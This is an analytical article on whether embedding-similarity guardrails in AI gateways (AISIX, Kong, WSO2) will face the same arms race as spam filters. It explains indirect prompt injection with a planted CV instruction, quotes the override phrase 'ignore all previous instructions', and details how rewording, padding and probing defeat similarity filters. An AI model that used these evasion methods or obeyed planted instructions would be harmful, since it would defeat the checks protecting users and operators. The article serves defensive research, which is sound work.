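# Will embedding-similarity guardrails repeat the spam filter arms race?

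## What similarity guardrails and spam filters do

A similarity guardrail checks text on its way to or from an AI model and blocks it if its meaning is close to that of a stored example of unwanted text. Several companies build these filters into AI gateways, the programs through which an organisation routes its traffic to AI models. The design is meant to catch reworded attacks that a list of forbidden phrases would miss. Email providers have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. Spam filters also check incoming text for signs that it is unwanted, and spammers rewrite their messages when a filter blocks them. Researchers have studied that contest for more than two decades, while similarity guardrails are only a few years old, so the history of spam filtering may help predict what will happen with guardrails.

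### Agents and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that lets such a model act through tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the program prompts the model, uses the output to choose a tool and its inputs, runs the tool, and puts the result into the next prompt. After a few rounds, the agent has read a lot of text that its user never saw, and strangers may have written some of it.

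Prompt injection is text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to how language models process text. A model receives the developer's instructions and outside material as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. For example, if a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so.

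Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers fixed with parameterised queries. These make the database engine treat outside input as data, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent fix, and David C thinks they may never get one, so only partial measures such as filters are left.

NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. The doctored CV is an example of indirect injection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these attacks are particularly hard to defend against because they arrive through content that neither the user nor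 the developer controls. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), indirect injection still succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases across five recent model settings. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists security vulnerabilities in real agent products, including EchoLeak and a flaw in GitHub Copilot.

### Embeddings and the blocking rule

A guardrail compares the meanings of texts by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* gives 1,536 numbers as the default length for text-embedding-3-small, a model that appears in the setup guides of all three products described below. A person could not easily say what any one of those numbers stands for.

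The usual comparison is cosine similarity. Think of each list as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, -1 if they point in opposite directions. For two embeddings *a* and *b*,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{|a|\,|b|}$$

where |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the arrows. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the bottom of the fraction drops out and the sum on top is the score.

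Here is an invented example with three numbers per text instead of 1,536. Each arrow has length 1.

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the listed attack |
|---|---|---|
| The listed attack itself | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | 1.00 |
| The same attack, reworded | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 0.77 |
| A user asking how to delete their own saved instructions | (0.60, 0.00, 0.80) | 0.48 |
| A question about the weather | (0.00, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 |

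The second score, for instance, is 0.80 × 0.48 + 0.60 × 0.64 + 0.00 × 0.60 = 0.768.

The blocklist is the set of stored examples of unwanted text. When a new text *t* arrives, the guardrail computes its embedding *e*(*t*), scores it against the embedding of every blocklist entry *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, and keeps the highest score. If that score reaches the threshold θ, the guardrail blocks the text:

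$$\text{block } t \text{ if } \max_i \cos\big(e(t),e(b_i)\big)\ge\theta$$

With a threshold of 0.47, this rule blocks the first three texts in the table, including the harmless one about saved instructions, and allows the weather question.

A threshold of 0.47 corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees, so each entry blocks any text whose embedding is within that angle of its own. Text outside that range for every entry passes, however harmful it is. Because only the highest score counts, adding an entry never unblocks anything, but it may block attacks that used to get through, legitimate texts, or both.

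### How three products apply the rule

API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* gives a worked example using AISIX, the company's AI gateway. An operator enters two attacks in the blocklist (API7 calls it a deny list), one of which reads "ignore all previous instructions and do what I say". The operator chooses text-embedding-3-small and sets the similarity threshold to 0.47. A question about tomorrow's weather in Shanghai gets an ordinary answer. When a second request tells the model, in different words, to disregard what it was told earlier and reply without limits, AISIX returns an error without contacting the model. API7 picked 0.47 to separate these two requests and advises against using it in production.

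AISIX also supports an allow list. The operator stores examples of wanted text, and the guardrail refuses any text whose similarity to every example falls below a separate threshold. API7's sample list for a shop has three questions, about refunds, missing packages and shipping addresses, with a threshold of 0.3. If a text matches both the allow list and the blocklist, AISIX blocks it. An allow list is much stricter than a blocklist and can refuse harmless messages. For example, "ok, thanks" resembles none of the three questions, and AISIX refuses the whole request if it contains even one such message, so the operator has to set the threshold low enough to admit small talk.

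AISIX scores each message in a conversation separately, starting with the newest, because a short attack would barely change the score of a long, ordinary conversation. By default, it checks only user messages, and at most eight of them. API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* explains that tool results have their own message type in the common Chat Completions format. An operator must therefore widen the setting to screen the web pages and emails that an agent fetches, which is where indirect injections appear.

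Checks on the model's replies and on its tool calls are separate options. API7's *AISIX 1.0.0* (2026), the company's account of the September release, says that blocking a tool's input prevents the action, while blocking its output withholds the result of an action that has already happened.

Kong and WSO2, two other gateway makers, sell the same design with different defaults. Kong released its version in September 2024. In Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy*, the operator writes deny and allow lists, and the deny list takes precedence. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* compares each prompt with allowed and denied phrases by cosine similarity.

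| Product | Score | What it checks by default | Threshold | What a blocked caller can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISIX | Similarity; higher is closer | Up to eight user messages, each on its own | No default; the operator must set one | The guardrail's name |
| Kong | Distance; lower is closer | The latest user message | The operator's choice | A short error message; the matched entry and its score if the operator turns on full reporting |
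| WSO2 | Similarity; higher is closer | The entire request, unless the operator names a field | 0.65 | The matched phrase and its score if the operator turns this on |

The details in the last column affect how quickly an adaptive attacker, who watches what gets blocked and changes the attack accordingly, can make progress. Such an attacker learns from even the shortest error that an attempt failed, and can learn how badly it failed from a matched entry and a score. Kong recommends its less informative replies for clients outside the organisation. API7 says in the development version of *Semantic Screening Guardrails* that it withholds the matched example so that callers cannot map out the policy by probing.

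Operators also differ in what they put on the lists. API7's entries are example attacks, much like a collection of known spam. The sample lists in Kong's *Use AI Semantic Prompt Guard plugin to govern your LLM traffic* contain subjects instead. They allow cloud infrastructure and software development, and deny malware, social engineering, dating and politics. The mechanism is the same, but a list of subjects is used to keep an assistant on topic, whereas a list of attacks is used to recognise an opponent, as in spam filtering.

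### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A filter can let an attack through or block a legitimate text. Recall measures how well it avoids the first error and the false positive rate how often it commits the second:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{attacks blocked}}{\text{all attacks}}\qquad\text{false positive rate}=\frac{\text{legitimate texts blocked}}{\text{all legitimate texts}}$$

Both depend on the threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson that uses spam as its example, explains that a higher threshold reduces both correct and mistaken blocks because fewer texts of either sort reach it. In the table of invented scores above, moving the threshold from 0.47 to 0.50 releases the innocent question at 0.48 and still stops the reworded attack at 0.77. If a further rewording of the attack scored 0.40, no threshold could stop it and let the innocent question pass, because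 the question scores higher. Tuning the threshold helps only to the extent that attacks and innocent texts have different scores, and an attacker who rewrites text is trying to make those scores overlap.

A recall figure on its own means little, because a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. Google adds that such measures apply to one fixed threshold and change when it moves. A fair comparison of recall before and after an attacker rewrites the text therefore uses the same threshold, which also keeps the false positive rate the same.

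A small false positive rate can also be misleading when attacks are rare. If a gateway handles a million texts a day, 100 of them attacks, a guardrail with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will block 90 attacks and 9,999 legitimate texts. Fewer than 1% of its blocks are correct. An operator facing that many complaints will probably raise the threshold, which lowers recall even if attackers haven't adapted.

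Operators also can't look up the right threshold, because it depends on the embedding model. In API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, a threshold of 0.55 blocked no ordinary requests with one OpenAI model but 55% of them with a Google model. WSO2's ready-made threshold of 0.65 is therefore a starting point at best, and WSO2 treats it as one. API7 also stresses that the similarity score is not the probability that a text is malicious. For example, a customer who quotes an attack in order to report it has written a harmless message that is very similar to a blocklist entry.

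### What a spam filter decides

A spam filter decides whether an incoming message goes to the inbox or the spam folder. It can make the same two errors as a guardrail, letting spam into the inbox or sending ham (legitimate email) to the spam folder. Some filters check messages against a list. Early systems, for example, stored a similarity digest, a short code computed from each known spam message, and looked for new mail with a similar code. Other filters learn from examples of spam and ham, and typically output an estimated probability that a message is spam. A similarity guardrail combines a list with a learned model. The operator writes the list by hand, and an embedding model, which its makers also offer for search, clustering and recommendations, is used to measure how close a text is to the entries on the list. In the basic design, the guardrail doesn't learn from its traffic. It changes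 only when somebody edits the list, moves the threshold or swaps the embedding model.

Above all, both filters face an opponent who controls the text. Spammers and attackers can reword it, pad it or send many versions, as long as the final version still works on its reader. Spam therefore has to make sense to a person, who loses interest if the offer becomes gibberish, whereas a model may follow an injection that few people would read to the end. A spam message that gets through usually wastes a few seconds of its reader's time, but one successful injection can make an agent with access to a mailbox forward private mail to the attacker.

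David C is wary of any defence that blocks known bad content, because an attacker can rephrase a forbidden sentence in endless ways. Vendors answer that embeddings match meaning, so rephrasing alone should not help. The AISIX example supports this for one rephrased request, but API7 chose both the request and the threshold. Measurement is needed to find out how many other rewordings would be caught.

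The comparison with spam makes that measurement more specific, because spammers have already tried the obvious ways to evade several kinds of filter. For each tactic, one can test whether it lowers a similarity guardrail's recall at a fixed threshold, and how many attempts or weeks that takes. One can also ask whether a better filter or something outside the filter ended the tactic's success against spam filters, and whether the same remedy is available to people who run agents.

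## 1997 to 2008: Matching new mail against known spam

The closest precedent for an embedding blocklist is the spam filter that compares each new message with a record of known spam. Most of these filters stored short codes computed from the messages. The codes took up little space, and mail providers could pool them without revealing their users' mail.

### Exact hashes

An ordinary hash function, such as MD5, computes a short code from a text of any length. Identical texts get identical codes, but changing a single character produces a completely different code. In 1998, Martin Hamilton offered changes to common mail programs that suppressed any message with exactly the same content as an earlier one. Someone replying in *FYI: Content-MD5(-Origin) hacks* (1998), a thread on an anti-spam mailing list, objected that legitimate messages also arrive more than once, for instance when the sender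 writes to a mailing list and also copies one of its subscribers.

Other people pooled their codes. On the mailing list of Exim, a mail server, nbecker (1999) quoted Mark Morley's account of a shared database of MD5 codes from spam traps, which are addresses that nobody uses for real correspondence. The database worked fairly well when a spam mailing reached a trap before it reached real users, but Morley said this didn't happen often. A similarity guardrail has the same weakness, because it can recognise only attacks that resemble something its operator has already seen or thought of.

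Spammers could also evade exact hashes easily. Damiani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues explain in *An Open Digest-based Technique for Spam Detection* (2004) that a few random characters anywhere in a message give it a unique hash, and readers hardly notice them. These characters are usually called hash busters. The Register (2003) reported that AT&T held a patent on foiling duplicate detection. The inventor, Robert J. Hall, proposed dividing an address list into groups and sending each group a different message, so a report about one version would give no protection against the others.

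### Codes that ignore small changes

The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses (DCC) system was meant to match messages despite such variations. According to Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses*, it grew out of fuzzy matching that Vernon Schryver ran on a company firewall from 1997. Rhyolite began writing the software in 2000, and mail systems have used it since the following winter.

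A mail system that takes part in DCC computes several checksums (short codes, like hashes) for each incoming message. It reports them to a DCC server along with the number of recipients. The server adds up everyone's reports and returns the totals. If the total for a message passes the mail system's own threshold, the system can reject the message as bulk mail.

Two of the checksums are fuzzy. According to the program's manual, Rhyolite Software's *DCC* (2007), they leave out details that don't affect the meaning, so nearly identical messages get identical codes. The codes must still match exactly. If a spammer varies only what the checksum leaves out, the code stays the same, but any other variation prevents a match. Rhyolite has therefore changed the fuzzy checksums several times as spam has changed. In its *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) Frequently Answered Questions*, the company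 warns that versions from 2005 detect bulk mail less well than later ones, and says that DCC cannot compute a fuzzy checksum for a very short message.

DCC counts copies of a message, whether or not anyone wanted them. Newsletters and mailing lists also have high counts, so each mail system needs a whitelist of the bulk senders its users have signed up for. In Rhyolite's example of DCC's effectiveness, if 80% of mail is spam and DCC identifies 70% of mail as spam, it detects 88% of spam. The 88% figure is correct only if the 70% includes no mail that people asked for.

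Razor, another shared database of spam, used several kinds of code at once. The readme for Razor 2.84 lists four, including an exact hash of the message body and a similarity digest called Nilsimsa. Razor decoded each message before hashing it, so its codes described the text a recipient saw and encoding tricks had no effect. Another kind of code, the ephemeral hash, covered only part of the message, chosen by a random number that changed from time to time. The readme for Razor 2.85 calls this "a moving target", since spammers couldn't know which part of their message to vary.

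### How the Nilsimsa digest works

Damiani and colleagues based their filter on Nilsimsa, an open-source algorithm that computes a similarity digest of a message. A small change to the message changes the digest only slightly, so a filter can compare digests to measure how close two messages are.

Nilsimsa slides a five-character window along the text, one character at a time. The program combines each new character with each pair of the four characters before it. If the window holds "cheap", the new character is p, and the triples are c-h-p, c-e-p, c-a-p, h-e-p, h-a-p and e-a-p. The program also uses two of these again with the letters in a different order, making eight triples in total. A small hash function turns each triple into a number from 0 to 255, and the program adds one to the counter with that number.

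A message of *n* characters has 8*n* − 28 triples, by the formula in Docs.rs' *nilsimsa 0.1.0*, the code of one version of the program. An email of 1,000 characters therefore has 7,972 triples, or about 31 for each of the 256 counters. Each counter supplies one bit of the digest: 1 if its count is above the average and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example with eight counters instead of 256:

| | Counts | Average | Digest |
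|---|---|---|---|
| Known spam | 5, 1, 4, 2, 6, 0, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Altered copy | 5, 2, 4, 2, 5, 1, 4, 2 | 3.1 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |

Five of the eight counts have changed, but only one bit has. Small edits rarely push a count across the average, so they change few bits of the digest.

To compare two full digests, the program counts the positions where the bits agree and subtracts 128, which is half of 256:

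$$\text{compare value}=\text{number of equal bits}-128$$

Identical digests score 128, and two random strings of bits score around 0 because they agree in about half their positions. Like cosine similarity, the compare value is a matter of degree, so the filter needs a threshold. But Nilsimsa depends on spelling, so "disappear" and "vanish" contribute quite different triples, while their embeddings should be similar.

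### Setting a threshold for a million digests

Nilsimsa's designer proposed treating two messages as the same if their compare value was above 24. Damiani and colleagues worked out how often that would happen by accident. They assumed that the digests of unrelated messages are like separate series of coin tosses. The number of equal bits then averages 128, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{256\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}=8$$

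A threshold of 24 is three standard deviations above the average. Damiani and colleagues give the probability of an accidental match as 1.35 in 10,000, which looks like a mistake, since three standard deviations correspond to 1.35 in 1,000. Either figure applies to a single comparison, but a filter compares each message with everything on its list, so the chance of an accidental match grows with the list.

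Suppose that a legitimate message has probability *p* of matching any one entry and that the list has *N* entries. If the matches are independent, the message escapes them all with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The false positive rate is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx Np\quad\text{when }Np\text{ is small}$$

With a million stored digests and a threshold of 24, the average legitimate message would have 1,350 accidental matches, or 135 by the printed figure, so the filter would block practically all mail. Damiani and colleagues wanted at most one false positive in 100,000 messages, so they raised the threshold to 54. That is 6.75 standard deviations above the average, and it lowers the chance of an accidental match to 7.39 in a trillion. With a million digests, this gives about 7 false positives per million messages, which meets the target.

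The formula applies to any blocklist where a single match is enough to block an input, including a similarity guardrail's list, which grows as operators add new attacks. Doubling the list roughly doubles the false positive rate, unless the new entries match the same inputs as the old ones. To hold the rate steady, an operator has to raise the similarity threshold, and the filter then misses more of the reworded copies it was supposed to catch.

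All of this depends on the coin-toss assumption, which Damiani and colleagues stated and partly checked on 2,500 spam messages and 2,500 legitimate messages from the online discussion group comp.risks. They found no false positives at a threshold of 54.

### Four disguises

Damiani and colleagues then disguised spam in four ways and measured how far the compare value fell.

| Disguise | Largest change tested | Result at a threshold of 54 |
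|---|---|---|
| Random characters at the end | 250% of the original length | Still matched |
| Synonyms | 20% of the text | Still matched |
| Look-alike characters, as in "s3cur1ty" | 30% of the text | Matched until about 20% |
| Extra text aimed at the digest | 20% of the original length | About 10% was enough to prevent a match |

Adding random characters does little at first because their triples spread evenly over the counters. All the counts rise together, so most counters stay on the same side of the dividing line. Substituting look-alike characters does more damage per character. Each substitution alters 24 triples, so five scattered ones alter 120, while replacing a whole five-letter word alters fewer than 70. But a message full of digits and odd symbols is hard to read, and Damiani and colleagues expected spammers' messages to become unreadable before they had enough substitutions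 to get past the filter.

They also judged that replacing more than 20% of a text with synonyms would change its meaning, because few words have exact synonyms. That limit was reasonable for a program with a thesaurus, but it no longer holds, because a language model can rewrite an entire paragraph and keep its meaning. Digests based on spelling are poorly suited to matching such a rewrite with the original, which is what embeddings are meant to help with.

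The aimed attack requires the spammer to know how the digest works. The spammer finds counters with low counts and adds text whose triples raise them, which turns zeros in the digest into ones. Damiani and colleagues had tried to make this harder by comparing the counters with their median instead of their average, but the attack still needed only about 10% extra text. They estimated that it was 20 times as efficient as adding random characters.

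They proposed computing several digests of each message, using a different hash function for each. Text added to defeat one function had little effect on a digest made with another, even when the spammer added more than twice the amount needed to defeat the first. A mail server would store a digest of each known spam message for every function. When new mail arrived, the server would pick two functions at random and compare the corresponding digests. The spammer couldn't predict which two, and so would have to disguise the message from all of them.

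This requires more storage and network traffic. Using a new secret function for every check would be harder to attack, but servers could not compute and store the digests in advance. The main question about the remedy is how much more text it would take to defeat two or ten functions at once. The answer is unknown because Damiani and colleagues aimed the added text at only one function in their experiment.

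### The 2008 retest

Other researchers often cited these results as evidence that similarity digests resisted disguise. Sarafijanovic, Perez and Le Boudec (2008), in *Improving Digest-Based Collaborative Spam Detection*, repeated the simplest of the four tests. They took 20 spam messages from a public collection, made two copies of each, added random characters to both copies and compared the digests. Their curve closely followed the original one up to 250% added text. They continued to 800%, and the average compare value dropped below 54 slightly beyond the point where Damiani and colleagues had stopped. The digest was therefore vulnerable to the crudest of the four disguises, which takes a spammer almost no effort.

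Filters could still detect heavily padded spam because some pairs of copies matched, and a new copy could match any of the many already in the database. But as the proportion of matching pairs fell, more of the mailing would reach inboxes before the database had enough copies to catch the rest. A spam filter is still useful if it misses the first copies but stops most of the later ones, whereas an attacker who plants one injection for one agent may need only one copy to get through.

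Accidental matches were far more common than expected. Sarafijanovic and colleagues compared 50 legitimate emails with a database of 100 others, half of them spam. At a threshold of 54, about 2% of the pairs matched when the researchers left out the email headers, and about 7.5% matched when they included them. The coin-toss calculation had predicted 7.39 matches per trillion pairs, so even the lower rate was nearly three billion times the predicted one.

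Much of the gap arises because people writing in the same language use some letter triples far more often than others, so unrelated messages tend to have high counts for the same triples. In *Resolving FP-TP Conflict in Digest-Based Collaborative Spam Detection* (Sarafijanovic, Perez and Le Boudec, 2008), unrelated but readable texts had compare values centred on about 30 instead of 0. The threshold of 24 that Nilsimsa's designer proposed would have matched most of them. Legitimate emails also quote one another and discuss the same news, which produces further matches.

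The list-size formula shows how much the assumption matters:

| Threshold and source of *p* | False positive rate with 10 entries | With 100 entries | With a million entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24, coin-toss assumption | 1.3% | 12.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 54, coin-toss assumption | Under 0.0001% | Under 0.0001% | 0.0007% |
| 54, 2% measured on real email | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for a list that contains only spam. Half the stored messages in the test were legitimate, and emails from the same discussions may have caused many of the matches. Such matches also cluster on certain messages, which breaks the formula's assumption of independence. Sarafijanovic and colleagues could not obtain the original program or emails, and they acknowledged that a programming error in either experiment might explain the difference. Still, success on one collection of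 mail is a weak reason to recommend a filter that fails on another ordinary collection.

Raising the threshold to 90 reduced accidental matches almost tenfold, but there were still too many for practical use, and the higher threshold made it easier to hide spam by padding it. No setting of this digest gave both good recall and an acceptable false positive rate. Embedding models raise the same concern because unrelated texts don't always score near 0 with them either, as API7's calibration illustrated.

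### Digests of short samples

Sarafijanovic and colleagues proposed taking several digests from each message. Their program cut 60-character samples starting at random positions and computed a Nilsimsa digest for each. It scored the similarity of two emails as the highest compare value between any sample from one and any sample from the other.

Padding can't dilute fixed-length samples taken entirely from the original message. Copies of the same spam still matched when they contained eight times as much random text as original text, even with a threshold of 90. API7's gateway scores the messages in a conversation one by one for a similar reason, although a single message can also be long. Sarafijanovic and colleagues expected their method to work equally well against readable padding, including the innocent words spammers were adding to fool learned filters, but they tested only random characters.

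More samples also mean more chances for unrelated emails to match. At a threshold of 90, the new method had about as many accidental matches as the old one had at 54. Many of these came from things that appear in all sorts of email, such as formatting information, greetings and standard phrases. In their second paper, Sarafijanovic and colleagues therefore added a collection of known good mail. Before checking a new message against the shared database, the program deleted every sample from the message that resembled something in this collection.

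About 10% of unrelated pairs matched without this step. None matched in 800 comparisons with it, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.46%. All copies of the same spam still matched. The experiment used only 20 emails of each kind, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

Their system did not block a message after one match. It counted the matches in the database and blocked the message if the count exceeded a bulk threshold *T*. Counting changes the false positive rate to

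$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{T}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

With *T* = 0, this is the earlier formula for a list on which one match is enough. In a database of 100,000 messages, a legitimate email would have about 10,000 accidental matches at *p* = 10% and about 460 at *p* = 0.46%. The bulk threshold has to be higher than the number of accidental matches, so removing the ordinary-looking samples lets the filter react to a spam mailing after roughly one-twentieth as many copies.

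A similarity guardrail could also use a collection of known good text, but counting copies would be harder to adopt because a gateway may never receive a hundred copies of the same attack.

### Randomised word lists

Another family of filters compared words instead of letters. One method, I-Match, keeps only the words of a message that appear in a fixed list of informative words, called a lexicon, and hashes the resulting set. Reordering the message or adding random strings doesn't change the hash, but adding or removing one lexicon word changes it completely.

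*Improved robustness of signature-based near-replica detection via lexicon randomization* (Kolcz, Chowdhury and Alspector, 2004) made I-Match less sensitive to small changes in a message by using several lexicons, each missing some words chosen at random. Each message gets one code per lexicon, and two messages match if any of their codes agree. If a spammer changes one word, the codes from lexicons that lack the word stay the same.

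Suppose that each of *K* lexicons omits a share *q* of the words, and that the spammer changes *m* words. A given lexicon lacks all of them with probability *q* to the power *m*, so the chance that at least one code survives is

$$1-(1-q^m)^K$$

As a hypothetical example, if ten lexicons each omit a random 30% of the words, a match has a 97% chance of surviving one changed word, a 61% chance of surviving two, and only a 2% chance of surviving five. Random lexicons therefore protect well against light editing but poorly against a thorough rewrite.

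Kolcz and colleagues found that the method raised the recall of near-duplicates in large collections of web pages and spam by as much as 40% to 60% in relative terms. A relative gain of 40% would raise recall from 50% to 70%, for example. In a companion paper on email, Kolcz, Chowdhury and Alspector (2004) reported that grouping related words also made the codes more stable.

Kolcz and colleagues knew about cosine similarity but considered it too demanding for this job. Comparing documents directly often took more time and memory than a large system could spare, whereas looking up a code is fast. A gateway with a few hundred blocklist entries can make the direct comparisons that large mail systems usually could not. Direct comparison removes one weakness of the old filters, in which a small edit changed the entire code. The choice of threshold and the length of the list remain problems.

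### Matching alongside a learned filter

By 2007, matching systems were common, but operators did not always give them much weight. Sarafijanovic and Le Boudec (2007) report that the mail filter at EPFL, a Swiss university, counted a match in Razor about as heavily as a subject line in capital letters, and much less heavily than the score from a filter trained on examples of spam and legitimate mail. They suspected that whoever set the weights wanted to avoid blocking legitimate mail. Matching did not die out, however. Rhyolite released a new version of DCC in March 2024, and *RETSim* (2024) lists blocking spam campaigns as one use of its newer method for finding near-duplicate text.

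Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) described matching as a good complement to a learned filter. A spammer who has to beat only a learned filter can experiment until one message gets through, then send it to hundreds of millions of people. A matching system recognises the repeated message, so the spammer has to vary it, and every variant still has to get past the learned filter.

Spammers put the offer in a picture and surrounded it with text that was random enough to defeat matching and harmless enough to defeat the learned filter. Software that reads text in images was too slow for mail servers, so filter makers began matching the images instead. Spammers responded by altering each image at random or cutting it into pieces that the recipient's mail program put back together.

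## 1998 to 2009: Learned filters and the addition of innocent words

Spammers put harmless text around those pictures to get past learned filters, which classify a message by its words. Such a filter can stop even the first copy of a new mailing. But ordinary words make it less likely to block a message, and a spammer can add as many as will fit.

### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

A naive Bayes filter starts from mail that people have already sorted into spam and ham, and counts how often each word appears in each pile. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, described an early version in 1998. For a new message with words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the filter computes

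$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid\text{message})}{P(\text{ham}\mid\text{message})}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ham})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{ham})}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. It is zero when spam and ham are equally likely and rises as spam becomes more likely. The first term on the right depends only on how common spam is. Each word then contributes a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ham. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold.

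The method is naive because it treats words as independent. In real mail, "free" and "money" often appear together, so the filter counts much the same evidence twice. Sahami and colleagues doubted that its probabilities were accurate, but they found a threshold of 99.9% reasonable in practice. They set it that high because losing a legitimate message is usually much worse than receiving a junk one.

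They tried the filter on one person's mail for a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages, or 80%, and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. Two were news stories about hype in the search engine industry. The third was junk mail that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...". A similarity guardrail makes the same kind of mistake when it blocks a customer who quotes an attack to report it.

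### A worked sum

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a simpler version. Paul Graham, a programmer, used about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones to estimate, for each word, the probability *p* that an email containing it is spam. The program counted every appearance in legitimate mail twice, to make false positives rarer, and kept *p* between 0.01 and 0.99. To score a message, it used only the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5. If spam and ham are equally common, the weight of a word is

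$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Graham gives the fifteen words for a real and rather unusual spam message. Here they are with their weights, using natural logarithms:

| Words | Probability *p* | Weight of each word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| madam, promotion, republic | 0.99 | +4.6 | +13.8 |
| enter, quality, investment, valuable | 0.82 to 0.91 | +1.5 to +2.3 | +7.7 |
| shortest, mandatory | 0.05 | −3.0 | −6.0 |
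| standardization, sorry, supported, people's, organization, very | 0.07 to 0.15 | −2.5 to −1.8 | −13.3 |
| All fifteen | | | +2.2 |

The total is 2.23 to two decimal places, which corresponds to a spam probability of 0.903. Graham's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a total of 2.20, so the filter barely caught this message.

Suppose the spammer had added the word "perl", the name of a programming language. In Graham's mail it had a probability of 0.01 and so a weight of −4.6. It would have replaced "valuable", the weakest of the fifteen words, and the total would have dropped to −3.9, which is a spam probability of 2%. The message would have reached the inbox with its sales pitch unchanged.

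Graham had seen this happen by accident. One spam message got through because it contained "perl", "python" and the name of a friend. This was not very worrying, because few other people's filters would have treated those words as innocent. In *Plan for Spam FAQ*, Graham argued that adding words would fail in general. Neutral words would not be among the fifteen words the filter counted. Strongly innocent words, such as friends' nicknames or the jargon of one's job, differ from person to person, so spammers couldn't find out what they were.

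The argument assumes that each person has a filter trained on their own mail. It is much weaker when a provider trains one filter for all its users, because spammers can then look for words that are innocent on average, and a list that works for one inbox works for the rest. Similarity guardrails are closer to shared filters, since many operators use the same few embedding models.

### What spammers did at Hotmail

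Microsoft's early filters learned from mail that 20 users had sorted by hand, and then stayed the same for months. According to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, this worked for a while because spam changed little. Once filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which innocent ones to add.

Some spammers targeting Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, replaced letters in words such as "free" with numeric codes. The filter didn't recognise the encoded words, but the recipient's mail program displayed them normally. In 2003, 5% of spam sent to Hotmail used this trick. It was easy to detect because legitimate senders rarely encode an ordinary letter, and spammers gave it up soon after Microsoft and others began looking for it. By 2004, its share had fallen to 0%.

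The other trick was to break words up with invisible formatting tags. There are many ways to do that, some of them hard to detect, and the trick's share of Hotmail's spam rose from 7% to 15% over the same period. Filter makers can eliminate a trick that has only one form, but a trick with many forms still works after they learn to detect one of them. Rewording also takes many forms, which is a bad sign for a guardrail whose operator adds one wording at a time to a blocklist.

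Spammers also began to combine more tricks in each message. Notes from a 2004 email conference, on the Apache software foundation's wiki (2004), record a talk by Geoff Hulten of Microsoft on two samples of Hotmail's spam taken about a year apart. The average number of tricks per message rose from 1.33 to 1.73. The trick of adding links to respectable websites was almost absent from the first sample but appeared in 10% of the second.

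In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004) analysed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% used some trick to get past filters. One trick that stayed popular was writing innocent words in white on a white background, so that the filter read them but the recipient didn't see them, although a filter can learn to treat such text as a sign of spam. Messages with no tricks were becoming more common, and Graham-Cumming thought that some spammers had noticed that their disguises made spam easier to spot.

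Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that some filtering techniques did well on years of stored mail, but that spammers adapted within a week of the techniques' introduction at Hotmail, where they could open accounts to test their messages. Whether spammers made any lasting progress is less clear. Filters performed about equally well on old and new collections of email, provided that their training mail was recent, so spammers may simply have been rotating from one trick to another.

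### Choosing the words without feedback

By 2003, filters like Graham's were common enough for spammers to target them. Graham (2003) pointed out in *So Far, So Good* that spammers could get past such a filter only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones. Spammers were trying both, but Graham's own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam.

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), an article by Graham-Cumming, notes that opinions on whether added words worked seemed to depend on what people were selling. Companies with other kinds of filter said that added words worked, and makers of Bayesian filters said that they didn't. The title uses "poisoning" for added words in general, including those that never affect a filter's training. Graham-Cumming separated passive attacks, in which the spammer learns nothing about the result, from active ones, in which the spammer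 finds out what got through. At a conference in 2004 he had presented two attacks on one filter, one that failed and one that worked but was impractical.

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested passive attacks in the same year. They took one very short spam message, made 1,000 versions for each number of added words, and sent them through two filters. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also answer "unsure", did much worse:

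| Words added | Random dictionary words: passed as ham | Common English words: passed as ham |
|---|---|---|
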